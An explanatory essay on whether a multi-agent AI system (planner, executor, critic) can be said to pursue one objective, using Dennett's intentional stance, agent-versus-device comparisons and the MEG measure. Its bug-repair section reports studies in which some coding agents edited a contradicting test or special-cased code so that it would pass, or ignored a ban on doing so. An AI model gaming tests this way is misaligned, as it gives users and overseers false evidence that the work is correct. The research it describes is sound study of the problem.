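# Ascribing a single objective to an AI system built from planners, executors and critics

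## Planners, executors, critics and the idea of one objective

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn one into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code, which sends the model a request, runs any tools its reply calls for and feeds the results back. Many agents in use in 2026 combine several model calls, each with its own instructions and job. One call plans the work, another carries it out and a third checks the result.

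Seen from outside, a system of planners, executors and critics takes in a request and returns a piece of work, so people readily describe the whole as having a goal. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor, including separate planners, workers and a judge, as working "toward a single goal", which in one run was to build a web browser from scratch. The phrase can be a figure of speech, but anyone who means it as a claim about the system has to say what would make it false.

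### How the loop works

A component is one model call or program with its own role in the system. The planner chooses the steps, the executor carries them out, and the critic accepts or rejects the result. Many authors call the executor a "worker" or "coder" and the critic a "judge" or "evaluator". The controller is the ordinary code that passes messages between components and determines when the loop stops.

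In a typical loop, the controller sends the user's request to the planner, which returns a list of steps. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes a planner prompt that calls for two to five short subtasks, such as locating the function that raises an error, reading the code around it and applying the minimal fix. The controller passes the steps to the executor, which edits files and runs tools, and then passes the outcome to the critic. If the critic rejects the work, the controller sends the critic's reasons back and starts another round. The loop ends when the critic accepts the work or, because that might never happen, when the controller reaches a maximum number of rounds.

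Real systems use different sets of roles. *AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-repair pipeline with five roles. A Planner writes the steps, a Coder writes a patch, and a Tester writes tests for it. The controller runs those tests in a sealed container. If a test fails, a Debugger receives the error output and rewrites the code, up to three times. A Critic then reads all the results and returns PASS or FAIL. The system in *SelfHeal* (2026) uses only an agent that writes fixes and a critic that judges them, for at most three rounds.

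Such loops are now ordinary product features. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) shows programmers how to build one, using one call to generate and another to evaluate. The company's coding tool, Claude Code, includes the loop as a built-in command, and Tencent's *Keep CodeBuddy Working Until a Goal Is Met* describes nearly the same command in a rival tool.

### Policies, utility functions and attributed objectives

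Asking what a system pursues requires a description of what it does. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each thing the system may have observed. For a whole bug-repair system, the observation is the bug report together with the code, and the action is the code that comes back. The components' own policies combine to produce it. Write h for the observation, p for a plan and a for a version of the code. Before any checking, the chance of version a is

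π₀(a | h) = Σₚ planner(p | h) × executor(a | p, h),

a sum over all the plans that the planner might have written.

The critic changes the policy even though it writes no code. Suppose half of the executor's versions are correct, the critic accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, and every rejection leads to a fresh try. Out of 100 versions, the critic accepts 45 correct and 15 wrong ones, so three quarters of the accepted code is correct, although no component became better at repairing bugs. The improvement comes from how the components are combined, which is one reason to describe the whole system as well as its parts.

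A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When it scores single steps, it is called a reward function. Under a strict definition, a system pursues a utility function if no other policy available to it would yield higher expected utility, and if this stays true when circumstances change. Weaker definitions allow for mistakes.

An attributed objective is a utility function that someone ascribes to the whole system because it explains the system's behavior, whether or not it is written anywhere inside. Kumar and colleagues, for example, treat their five-role pipeline as one policy with a reward of 1 when every test that the bug had broken now passes and no other test has started to fail. But the loop itself runs on different signals, the tests that the Tester wrote and the Critic's verdict, so we have to check whether the pipeline behaves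 as if it maximized the official reward rather than infer this from the formula.

### A bug-repair system and three candidate objectives

An example system has one planner, one executor and one critic. A user reports that a palindrome checker rejects "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama", although it should ignore capitals and punctuation. The planner lists steps, the executor edits the code and runs the visible tests, and the critic reads the report, the changed code and the test results. A controller repeats this until the critic approves or ten rounds have passed, then returns the latest version.

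The system's objective could plausibly be to fix the bug, to pass the visible tests, or to get the critic's approval. The table shows what we would expect under each objective in three cases. In the last case, the repair extends to a second file. A visible test covers that file, but the critic receives neither the file nor the test result.

| Attributed objective | Ordinary case | One test contradicts the bug report | Critic cannot see the second file |
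|---|---|---|---|
| The bug is fixed | Correct code, all tests pass, critic approves | Correct code that fails the wrong test | Both files correct |
| The visible tests pass | The same | Code with a special exception that satisfies the wrong test | Both files good enough to pass their tests |
| The critic approves | The same | Whichever version this critic accepts, which depends on whether it goes by the report or by the test results | First file in order, no prediction about the second |

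Any number of runs of the ordinary kind would leave the choice between the rows open.

Both of the other cases are plausible. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), coding agents wrote test suites from specifications, and on average 12% of the tests were invalid. Critics can also have a partial view. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the evaluator in the built-in loop judges only what the working model has already put into the conversation, without running commands or reading files.

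Researchers have often studied how agents respond to a wrong test, mostly with single agents. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification and allowed up to ten submissions with feedback. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had followed the tests over the specification. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) took the same approach with 20 small tasks, including the palindrome function, each with four right tests and one wrong one. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never satisfied the wrong test. GPT-5.6 Sol got around it in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, by editing the test or adding a special case to the code.

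With similar tools and identical instructions, "the bug is fixed" predicts what some executors do better, while "the visible tests pass" is a better prediction for others. Ozer and Nti then added one sentence to the prompt, stating that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test. The behavior disappeared in all 280 further episodes, across seven models. The sentence may have replaced one objective with another. The executors may also have had a single objective throughout, something like "do what the prompt ranks highest", which the original prompt left unclear by not specifying the ranking. Either way, the prompt belongs in the description of the system, and an objective inferred from the model alone would have failed to predict the behavior under both prompts.

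### Four things that go by the name of objective

Each of the three candidates comes from something that people already call the system's objective, and these things are easy to confuse.

One candidate for the system's objective is the user's instruction, but the system may rewrite it along the way. An engineer at Anthropic gave a planner a one-sentence request for a retro game maker, and the planner expanded it into a specification of sixteen features spread over ten stages. The components that built and checked the program worked from that specification.

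Another consideration is what each component was trained or prompted to do. Developers train coding models largely on tasks with test suites, rewarding them for passing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that tests can pass a wrong repair or fail a right one, so training sometimes strengthens the wrong behavior. Prompts narrow each component's role further. In Lin's account, Cursor's workers concentrate on their assigned task and ignore the big picture. The Decoder reports that in a later version of the system, planners write no code and workers do no planning. If that system has the goal of building a browser, we should not expect to find that goal in the workers' prompts.

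The controller's stopping rule determines when the loop ends, but the loop can end in an outcome that no part of the system favors. In *SelfHeal*, the controller returns the third version of the code even if the critic has just rejected it, and nobody would infer that the system aims at rejected code. A critic's approval does not guarantee quality either. The engineer at Anthropic watched early versions of an evaluator identify real faults and then approve the work anyway.

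A stopping rule can still affect behavior once a component has information about it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them to write code around it. Of the agents that worked alone and also read that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 ignored the ban. Of the agents in teams that did not read this and had not yet seen any teammates' work, 4 of 68 did. Being in a team does not explain the difference, because 33% of the team agents that did read it ignored the ban in their first round, before they could see any teammates' work.

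Whether a whole system pursues one objective is a question about the objective inferred from its behavior. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this the behavioral objective, the one that a system's behavior appears to optimize. The paper distinguishes it from the criterion that training used to select the system, and from any criterion that the trained system itself uses to choose between outputs. In a system of several components, the behavioral objective need not match the objective of any part. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) analyzes a learning algorithm whose two halves each optimize something other than the reward, while the pair together behaves like one agent that maximizes the reward.

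### Prediction in new situations

It is too easy to find an objective that fits a system's past behavior. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective if we score whatever the cap does as 1 and everything else as 0. Jørgensen and colleagues make a similar point about a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Because that function permits any behavior, it makes no false predictions and no informative ones.

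The usual remedy goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of treating a thing as a rational agent when doing so predicts its behavior. Jørgensen and colleagues apply this idea to groups, ascribing agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behavior. The demanding version of this test uses situations unlike those from which someone inferred the objective, including ones where a component or its information has changed. Both of the harder columns in the table are situations of this kind. If someone inferred the objective "the bug is fixed" from a hundred ordinary repairs, that attribution passes if the system still produces correct code when a test is wrong and when the critic lacks some of its usual information.

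Sometimes the test cannot deliver a verdict, because the attribution is ill-defined, and this can happen in three ways.

There may be no objective that fits the system. Suppose the critic rejects version A of the repair and asks for version B, then rejects B and asks for A, and keeps alternating. If the executor produces A in the first round and complies each time, it ends with B after ten rounds and with A after nine. A utility function that ranks A above B gets the first result wrong, and the opposite ranking gets the second wrong. Indifference is compatible with both results but predicts neither. This system can be described completely without mentioning a goal, by saying that the controller alternates the versions until it reaches the round limit.

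More than one objective may fit a system's behavior. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to walk through mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" explain its behavior in training equally well. They predict different behavior only when the doors are blue and other objects are red, so until then we can't tell which objective the agent pursues. The ordinary column of the table also fits more than one objective. More evidence can resolve this, provided it comes from cases where the candidate objectives predict different behavior.

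The answer may also depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that any theory of such systems has to begin with clear definitions and boundaries, and the critic illustrates why. If the system includes only the planner and the executor, the critic is part of its environment. Getting the critic's approval is then an objective about the outside world, and a more lenient critic puts the same system in a new situation, where that objective predicts sloppier code. If the system includes all three, approval is an internal message, so the objective has to concern the code the system produces. Replacing the critic then creates a different system, and the objective ascribed to the old one may not be a valid basis for predicting its behavior.

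## The intentional stance: treating a system as an agent when that predicts best

Attributing an objective to a system is one way to predict its behavior. We could also predict what a bug-repair system will do by reading its controller's code and prompts or, in principle, by computing the electrical state of its servers. Dennett sorted such methods into three "stances". Attributing an objective belongs to the intentional stance, and he argued that a system has beliefs and desires if this stance reliably predicts what it does.

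### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduced the stances with a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, an observer derives the next move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the computer runs its program correctly and works out the next move from the program's instructions. The physical details matter only if a part breaks. From the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the program is also good and predicts the move that would be best for a player who wants to win and has the computer's information. This stance requires the least knowledge of the machine, but a weakness in the program can make the prediction wrong even when every part works.

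In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turned the intentional stance into a procedure. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The observer then predicts that the system will act on those beliefs to further those desires. For beliefs, Dennett suggested attributing to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate when the system falls short.

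For the palindrome checker, we credit the repair system with the information in the bug report, the code and the test results, and with wanting a working checker. We can then predict that the returned code will ignore capitals and punctuation, but not which lines will change. Dennett saw an advantage in this vagueness. In chess, the stance often fails to single out one move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen without any knowledge of how the player works inside.

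The rule for beliefs is harder to apply to a system whose components have not all received the same information. Suppose the executor has read a second file and the critic has not. From the objective "the bug is fixed", we can predict that the second file will be correct if we pool everything that any component has read, but we can predict nothing about that file if we count only what reaches the critic.

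*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a controller gives each component its own prompt, the same underlying model can therefore behave as if it believed one thing as the executor and another as the critic.

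### Lecterns and thermostats

Dennett's claim does not turn everything into an agent, as his example of the lectern in the room where he was speaking shows. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. But we already knew it would stay put, and we chose the belief and desire to match, so the description adds no predictive power.

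A thermostat is a borderline case. We can predict that it will start the boiler because it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder. The rule "below 20 degrees, switch on" is just as short and gives the same correct prediction. Dennett noted that the same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties its supposed beliefs to heat. He imagined adding an eye that can recognize shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the mechanism harder to reuse for another job, and makes the goal of a warm room more useful for predicting what it will do next. Dennett saw no point on this scale at which a device suddenly becomes a believer.

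Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter rule, which he called the unity condition. It allows talk of a goal only when the goal groups together episodes that no single mechanism groups. An animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, meets the condition, but a thermostat does not, nor does an animal that waves its tentacles whenever it detects one particular chemical.

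By this standard, the controller of a repair system has no goal, because one rule describes everything it does in the loop. It starts another round if the critic has rejected the work and rounds remain. The complete system is a better candidate for having a goal. It receives differently worded reports about different faults and makes different edits, but in every successful case a faulty program now works.

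### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a general standard for telling real patterns from imagined ones. He printed pictures of 900 dots arranged in black and white bars, with random errors in some dots. Listing the color of every dot, which he called sending the bit map, takes 900 bits for any such picture. By his standard, a pattern is real if some description of the picture is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

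Suppose nine of the 900 dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to identify one dot, so "bars, except at these nine dots" takes about 90 bits plus a short description of the bars. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the most efficient code needs about 730 bits. If half are wrong, it needs all 900 bits, and no pattern remains. Often the exceptions don't matter, and "bars with 25% noise" is enough to predict the next dot correctly three times out of four.

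Dennett applied the same standard to goals. He imagined a configuration that plays chess in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one fixed rule about their neighbors. To predict White's next move, an observer could compute the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or could work out White's best move and assume White will play it. The second method is sometimes wrong, but it avoids nearly all of the computation.

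In this sense, a goal is real if it supports predictions that simpler descriptions don't. The lectern's goal doesn't meet this test because "it stays put" is simpler and predicts the lectern's behavior just as well. But a more detailed description can also leave something out. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. If they didn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would have overlooked a real pattern in the broker's behavior.

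Two different patterns can also be equally real. Dennett described two observers, Brown and Jones, who bet on a woman's behavior using different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Both do well in the long run. When their predictions differ, each wins some of the bets and treats his losses as noise. Dennett held that there may be no deeper fact that makes either account the correct one.

A repair system could put two observers in the same position. Suppose that when a test contradicts the bug report, the system follows each half of the time, with no discoverable rule for which one it follows. An observer who takes the objective to be "the bug is fixed" and one who takes it to be "the visible tests pass" would each predict half of the results correctly, which is far better than guessing at random among all possible programs. Unlike with most rival objectives, more evidence would not help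 them choose between these two.

### An objective that no component has

Dennett's standard supports an argument that a composite system can have an objective that none of its parts has:

1. A system has an objective if treating it as a rational pursuer of that objective predicts its behavior, including in new situations, and cheaper descriptions miss what this predicts.
2. This depends only on what the system does. No part inside it has to contain the objective.
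3. When several parts work together, an objective can predict the behavior of the whole in this way without predicting the behavior of any part on its own.
4. So a system can have an objective that none of its parts has.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor would have objected to the first two premises. As Dennett describes Fodor's view, beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behavior also exists in the structures of the brain. Dennett answered that these are separate empirical claims, so someone can doubt the pattern in the brain without doubting the one in behavior. To show how order can arise without being specified in advance, he printed pictures of blurred bars and repeatedly changed small groups of neighboring dots to their majority color. Sharp edges appeared, although no step was an instruction to draw one.

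The second premise does not make every system with a single output an agent. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) notes that the code around an AI agent can hide a workflow of many components behind one interface, making them look like one coherent agent. Such an interface shows us where to observe the system's behavior, but not whether an objective predicts that behavior.

A hypothetical repair in which one visible test is wrong illustrates the third premise. The executor alone would write whatever passes the visible tests, including a special exception for the wrong one. The critic rejects any code that contradicts the bug report and explains the contradiction. When it rejects the executor's first version, the executor removes the exception, and the system returns code that follows the report, as the objective "the bug is fixed" predicts. That objective makes a false prediction about the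 executor alone. It doesn't describe the critic either, because a critic could have a perfect record by correctly rejecting bad code forever, without anything getting fixed.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also mentions reinforcement learning systems in which parts that are not agents, such as actors and learners, together form a goal-directed whole. Jørgensen and colleagues cite the philosophers List and Pettit, who count a group as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both, even when its members share no beliefs or desires.

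Dennett once explained the mind as a committee. In a 1978 passage, which he quotes in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), a programmer who wants a computer to understand English questions first divides it into "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like". By 2008, Dennett had changed his mind about this way of avoiding a little man in the brain who is the boss. But the passage still describes almost literally how programmers build planners, executors and critics.

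The argument shows only that such an objective is possible. If we replace the strict critic in the example with one that relies on the test results, the objective "the bug is fixed" no longer predicts what the system returns.

### When we already have the code and the prompts

The developers of a repair system have its code and prompts, so they can use the design stance. According to Dennett's *Real Patterns*, design-stance predictions take precedence over intentional-stance ones when the two conflict. Attributing an objective to the system would then be a convenience for people who haven't seen the code.

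This objection is right for some behavior. We should read the controller's code to predict what the system will output when a critic keeps alternating between two versions, or when the rounds run out after a rejection.

The objection is weaker for the rest of the behavior. Dennett observed in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. A language model is an extreme case. Its developers have access to every parameter, but they can get from those parameters to an output only by running the model, which is observing the system rather than predicting it.

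We take the intentional stance toward a component even when we predict its behavior by reading its prompt. A prompt that calls for a minimal fix lets us predict one only if we assume that the model will understand the request and carry it out competently.

Another reply doesn't depend on how hard the calculation is. Bennett distinguished two reasons for explaining behavior by goals. One is that we don't know the mechanism, and the other is that a goal groups together cases that have no mechanism in common. Having the code removes only the first reason. Someone with a complete record of the computation behind a hundred repairs would still need the idea of a fixed bug to state what the repairs have in common and to predict that the next bug will also get fixed somehow.

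So the serious alternative to a single objective is a description that gives each component its own small objective and adds the controller's rules for connecting them. In the example with the strict critic, the single objective is simpler and predicts the returned code equally well while that critic stays in place, but only the longer description also predicts what will happen if someone installs a more lenient one. Dennett thought the choice of stance should depend on the observer's role. He recommended the intentional stance for someone playing against the computer, the design stance for someone redesigning it and the physical stance for someone repairing it. Similarly, the single objective is enough for a user who wants to know what code will come back, but a developer who is about to change the critic needs the longer description.

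There is some evidence that ascribing goals to language-model agents helps predict their behavior. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing their task, reports that an observer can usually infer an agent's goal from the first half of a run and use it to forecast the second half far better than they could without it. The paper makes no claim about mental states, partly because critics have objected that researchers label a behavior with a psychological term and then treat the label as proof of the mental state. However, the study only compares forecasts made with and without a hypothesis about the goal, so it doesn't show that a goal predicts better than a good description of the mechanism. Forecasting the second half of a run is also a fairly easy test, since the second half usually resembles the first.

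### Comparing devices with agents

We need a common scale to compare the two kinds of description fairly. Asking only whether some goal fits isn't enough. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes roughly the latter approach, checking whether a machine's internal states can stand for beliefs updated by Bayes' rule and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, showed that every system has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, even if it is a trivial one. Most systems have many, partly because different goals can explain the same behaviour if we also assume different beliefs. If a repair system fixes the first of two broken files and leaves the second, we can say that it wants every file to work but believes there is only one, or that it cares only about the first. A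 companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished in principle.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, asked a question of degree instead. They treated a system as something that receives inputs x and returns outputs y, and compared two families of descriptions. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description specifies a utility function and derives the outputs from it. Each device d gives the observed outputs a probability P(y | x, d), and each utility function u gives them a probability P(y | x, u). Prior weights w, which add up to 1 within each family, combine them into two mixtures:

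D(y | x) = Σ w(d) × P(y | x, d), summed over all devices d

G(y | x) = Σ w(u) × P(y | x, u), summed over all utility functions u

If devices and agents are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = G(y | x) / (D(y | x) + G(y | x)).

A complicated description can get a lower prior weight, for instance one that halves with every additional bit of length. A falling stone is then a device, because Newton's laws explain the shape of its path and a goal of reaching the ground doesn't. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of Google DeepMind's Go program that proposes moves, is better described as an agent, even though it only reacts to the board. The goal of winning can be stated in a few words, while specifying the network's mapping from board positions to moves takes a huge list of numbers. For the thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

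The experiments took place in a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A triangle moved up, down, left or right along paths that the experimenters could choose. Its device description was a table that gave its next move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its previous move. There were 24 such combinations and more than 100 trillion possible tables. The method learned the table from the triangle's path. If a combination had occurred T times and the triangle had made a certain move n of those times, the device mixture gave that move a probability of (n + 1)/(T + 4) the next time the combination occurred.

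An agent description specified one balloon as the goal. The agent took one of the best moves toward that balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The method averaged the probability of the agent's path over values of ε from 0 to 1. If a path has T steps and always takes the only best move, this average is 1/(T + 1).

The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, −ln D for the device mixture and −ln G for the agent mixture. Lower scores are better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Dividing a score by 0.69 gives the number of bits an ideal code would need for the path, so the comparison uses the same standard that Dennett applies to his pictures.

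| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Detour to the blue balloon, 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changes goal midway, one goal per agent | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Changes goal midway, agents can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

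Guessing one of four moves at random has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.39, per step. Over the 25 steps of circling, the total is 34.7, so the agent description does worse than guessing there. For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the lead of 6.85 gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favor of an agent. The agent description also predicts the detour better, although the triangle took almost twice as many steps as necessary, so an agent doesn't have to be efficient. On random moves, both descriptions do slightly worse than guessing, yet the device description gets a probability of 92%. That probability only compares the two families, so it can be high even when neither predicts better than chance. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) avoids this problem by scoring a utility function directly against chance.

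These results show that the method works as intended in a simple world, with one example of each kind. They also depend on which goals the mixture includes. Here the only goals were the four balloons, so the score of 45.55 shows only that the wall-following triangle wasn't heading for a balloon. Someone might still naturally say that it wants to avoid walls. A repair system could likewise look like a device just because the right objective wasn't among the candidates.

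The result also depends on whether the comparison penalizes only length or also computing time. Orseau and colleagues point out that if only length counts, a device can never lose by more than a fixed amount, because it can contain a general program that takes any goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do. Counting computing time as well penalizes this program heavily, but it gives agents an unfair advantage, because their formulas use the best policy for each goal without counting the time needed to compute it. The paper suggests compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

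The objection about known code can be stated mathematically here, although Orseau and colleagues left the design stance out of their study. An observer who has a system's complete code can put nearly all of the prior weight on the correct device. The comparison then favors that device unless it penalizes computing time. With such a penalty, a device that runs a language model at every step can score lower than a short statement of the objective.

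### Planners that change the subgoal

On the path where the goal changes midway, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns toward the green one before reaching the first. Whichever balloon we choose as the goal, much of this path is a mistake for an agent with a single goal. The single-goal mixture therefore scores 92.14 and the device 64.49, where lower is better, which makes the device about a trillion times more likely.

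Orseau and colleagues then redefined agents to allow them to switch goals. At step t, an agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise switches. For the same path, the new definition lowers the agent score to 30.30 and makes the odds about 700 trillion to 1 in favor of an agent.

A switch at step t adds a penalty of about ln(t + 1) + ln N to the score, where N is the number of possible goals. With four balloons, a switch at step 20 adds 3.0 + 1.4 = 4.4 points, which is small compared with an improvement of 62. But because of the penalty, switching improves the score only if it's rare enough for each goal to explain several moves.

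A planner that issues a new subgoal every round creates this kind of path. If the executor has four options at each step, knowing the subgoal saves at most 1.39 points per step compared with guessing. When a new subgoal is introduced at step 20, it takes at least four steps for the savings to exceed the penalty for adding it if there are four possible subgoals, and at least eight if there are a thousand. If the planner changes the subgoal every two steps, the system will look like a device, or like noise, even if every subgoal is sensible.

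The switching rule also allows only about four switches in the first 100 steps, while a planner that issues a subgoal every five steps makes about twenty. An observer who has read the controller's code can fix this by building the planner's schedule into the switching rule. The observer then uses the design stance to predict when the switches happen and the intentional stance to predict the steps between them.

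A system may have an objective even if it gets a poor score for single goals, and a good score for switching goals doesn't show that it has a single objective. The switching rule predicts what the executor will do within a round, but it treats the next subgoal as a random draw, so it predicts almost nothing about the next round. If the system as a whole pursues one objective, that objective should help predict the subgoals. For example, if the critic rejects a palindrome checker because it mishandles commas, the objective "the bug is fixed" predicts that the next subgoal will concern punctuation.

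Ascribing an overall objective can reduce the score considerably. With a thousand possible subgoals, choosing ten at random adds 10 × ln 1000, or about 69 points. The better the overall objective predicts the subgoals, the more of this it can remove. If the subgoals change without any connection to the request, it removes none, and a succession of short-lived objectives describes the system better.

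Suppose someone repairs the bug by hand between two rounds and the planner receives the corrected code. If the system's objective is a working program, the planner should stop issuing subgoals for the repair, whereas a description in terms of random switches would lead us to expect another subgoal.

### Objects that are optimal by accident

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to defining agents by how well a goal compresses their behavior. One is that there's nothing to compress when a system has very few possible behaviors, such as a single yes-or-no decision. The formulas of Orseau and colleagues confirm this for a critic that receives the same input T times and accepts every time. The device description and an agent description with a goal of accepting both give this record a probability of 1/(T + 1), so the probability that the critic is an agent stays at one half however long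 the record becomes.

Their other objection concerns objects that achieve something by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water. Because the compression approach considers only what a system actually does, it may classify the rock as an agent. The rock itself may not be much of a problem, since the description "it stays where it is" is as short as any goal we could give it, so the two should roughly tie.

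The objection is more serious when the device description is long. Suppose an executor only looks up stored patches in a table, and the table happens to contain a correct patch for each of the hundred bug reports the executor has received so far. To describe this executor as a device, we would have to list all hundred patches. "The bug is fixed" is much shorter and predicts all hundred results, so the comparison strongly favors treating the executor as an agent. But on the next report, the executor finds no suitable patch and returns something useless.

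Kenton and colleagues would instead ask whether the system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. If the specification changed so that capitals counted, the table of patches would also stay the same, but an executor that reads the specification would write different code.

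## Measuring how well an objective explains a system's choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by treating all its options as equally likely. Unlike the comparison between agents and devices, MEG doesn't require a list of device descriptions. Without that list, however, it can't show that a goal predicts the choices better than a simple mechanical rule does, so even a thermostat gets the highest possible score if it always switches correctly.

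### From a utility function to a score

The paper's running example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each with probability one half. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves toward it 80% of the time. Calculating MEG takes four steps:

1. Choose the decision variables, which are the choices that the objective should explain. Here there is only one, the mouse's move.
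2. Choose the target variables, which are the outcomes that the utility function depends on. Here the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, with a utility of +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.
3. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level.
4. Check how well each of these policies predicts the real choices, subtract the result for uniform guessing, and keep the best score.

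The third step is needed because a utility function doesn't determine behavior on its own. A mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it. A mouse that always succeeds has an expected utility of 1, one that succeeds 80% of the time has 0.6, and one that moves at random has 0.

Many policies can achieve the same success rate. A mouse could also succeed 80% of the time by always finding cheese when it is on the left and finding it 60% of the time when it is on the right. The most random policy treats both sides alike, because the objective doesn't distinguish between them. Similarly, if an executor can return four versions of a program and two are correct, the most random policy with an 80% success rate returns each correct version 40% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time.

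Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify choosing the most random policy on the grounds that it would minimize the expected prediction error if an adversary could pick the true behavior from everything that fits the known constraint. They also explain that the randomness of each choice has to be measured given only the information available at that point, because measuring the randomness of the whole course of events would favor policies that take actions with unpredictable consequences.

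In symbols, with m standing for any of the policies from the third step,

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | o) − ln(1/N) ) ].

The sum runs over the decisions. For each one, d is the option the system chose, o is the information available for that decision, and N is the number of options. E is the average over the situations and choices the system's real policy produces. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

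For the mouse, uniform guessing scores ln(1/2) = −0.69. A model that predicts a move toward the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG, because the models for all other levels of expected utility do worse:

| Predicted chance of moving toward the cheese | Improvement over guessing, in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
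| 95% | 0.05 |
| 99% | −0.24 |
| 100% | Minus infinity |

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. The last row of the table shows why the calculation includes imperfect agents. Without them, a single wrong turn would rule out the objective.

For a single decision, the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), where β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. The mouse that chooses correctly 80% of the time has β = ln 2. Under this rule, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer, whereas the agents in Orseau and colleagues' grid make every kind of mistake equally often.

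If we don't know the utility function, we can calculate MEG for a class of them and take the highest score. For the mouse, only three utility functions over the cheese lead to different predictions. The mouse may prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent.

### Bounds, size and sign

MEG is never negative, because uniform guessing is always one of the available models. Its maximum is the sum of ln N over all decisions. A system reaches the maximum if its policy is the only optimal one. If an executor has four programs to choose from, two of them correct, and picks at random between the correct two, it scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69, half the maximum of 1.39.

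The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so larger systems can score higher without being more consistent. If the 80% mouse makes ten separate choices, it scores 1.9 in total, while a mouse that makes one perfect choice scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, and ten choices do provide more evidence than one. But to compare a three-component system with its executor alone, we should also divide each score by its maximum. The 80% mouse scores 28% of the maximum whether it makes one choice or ten.

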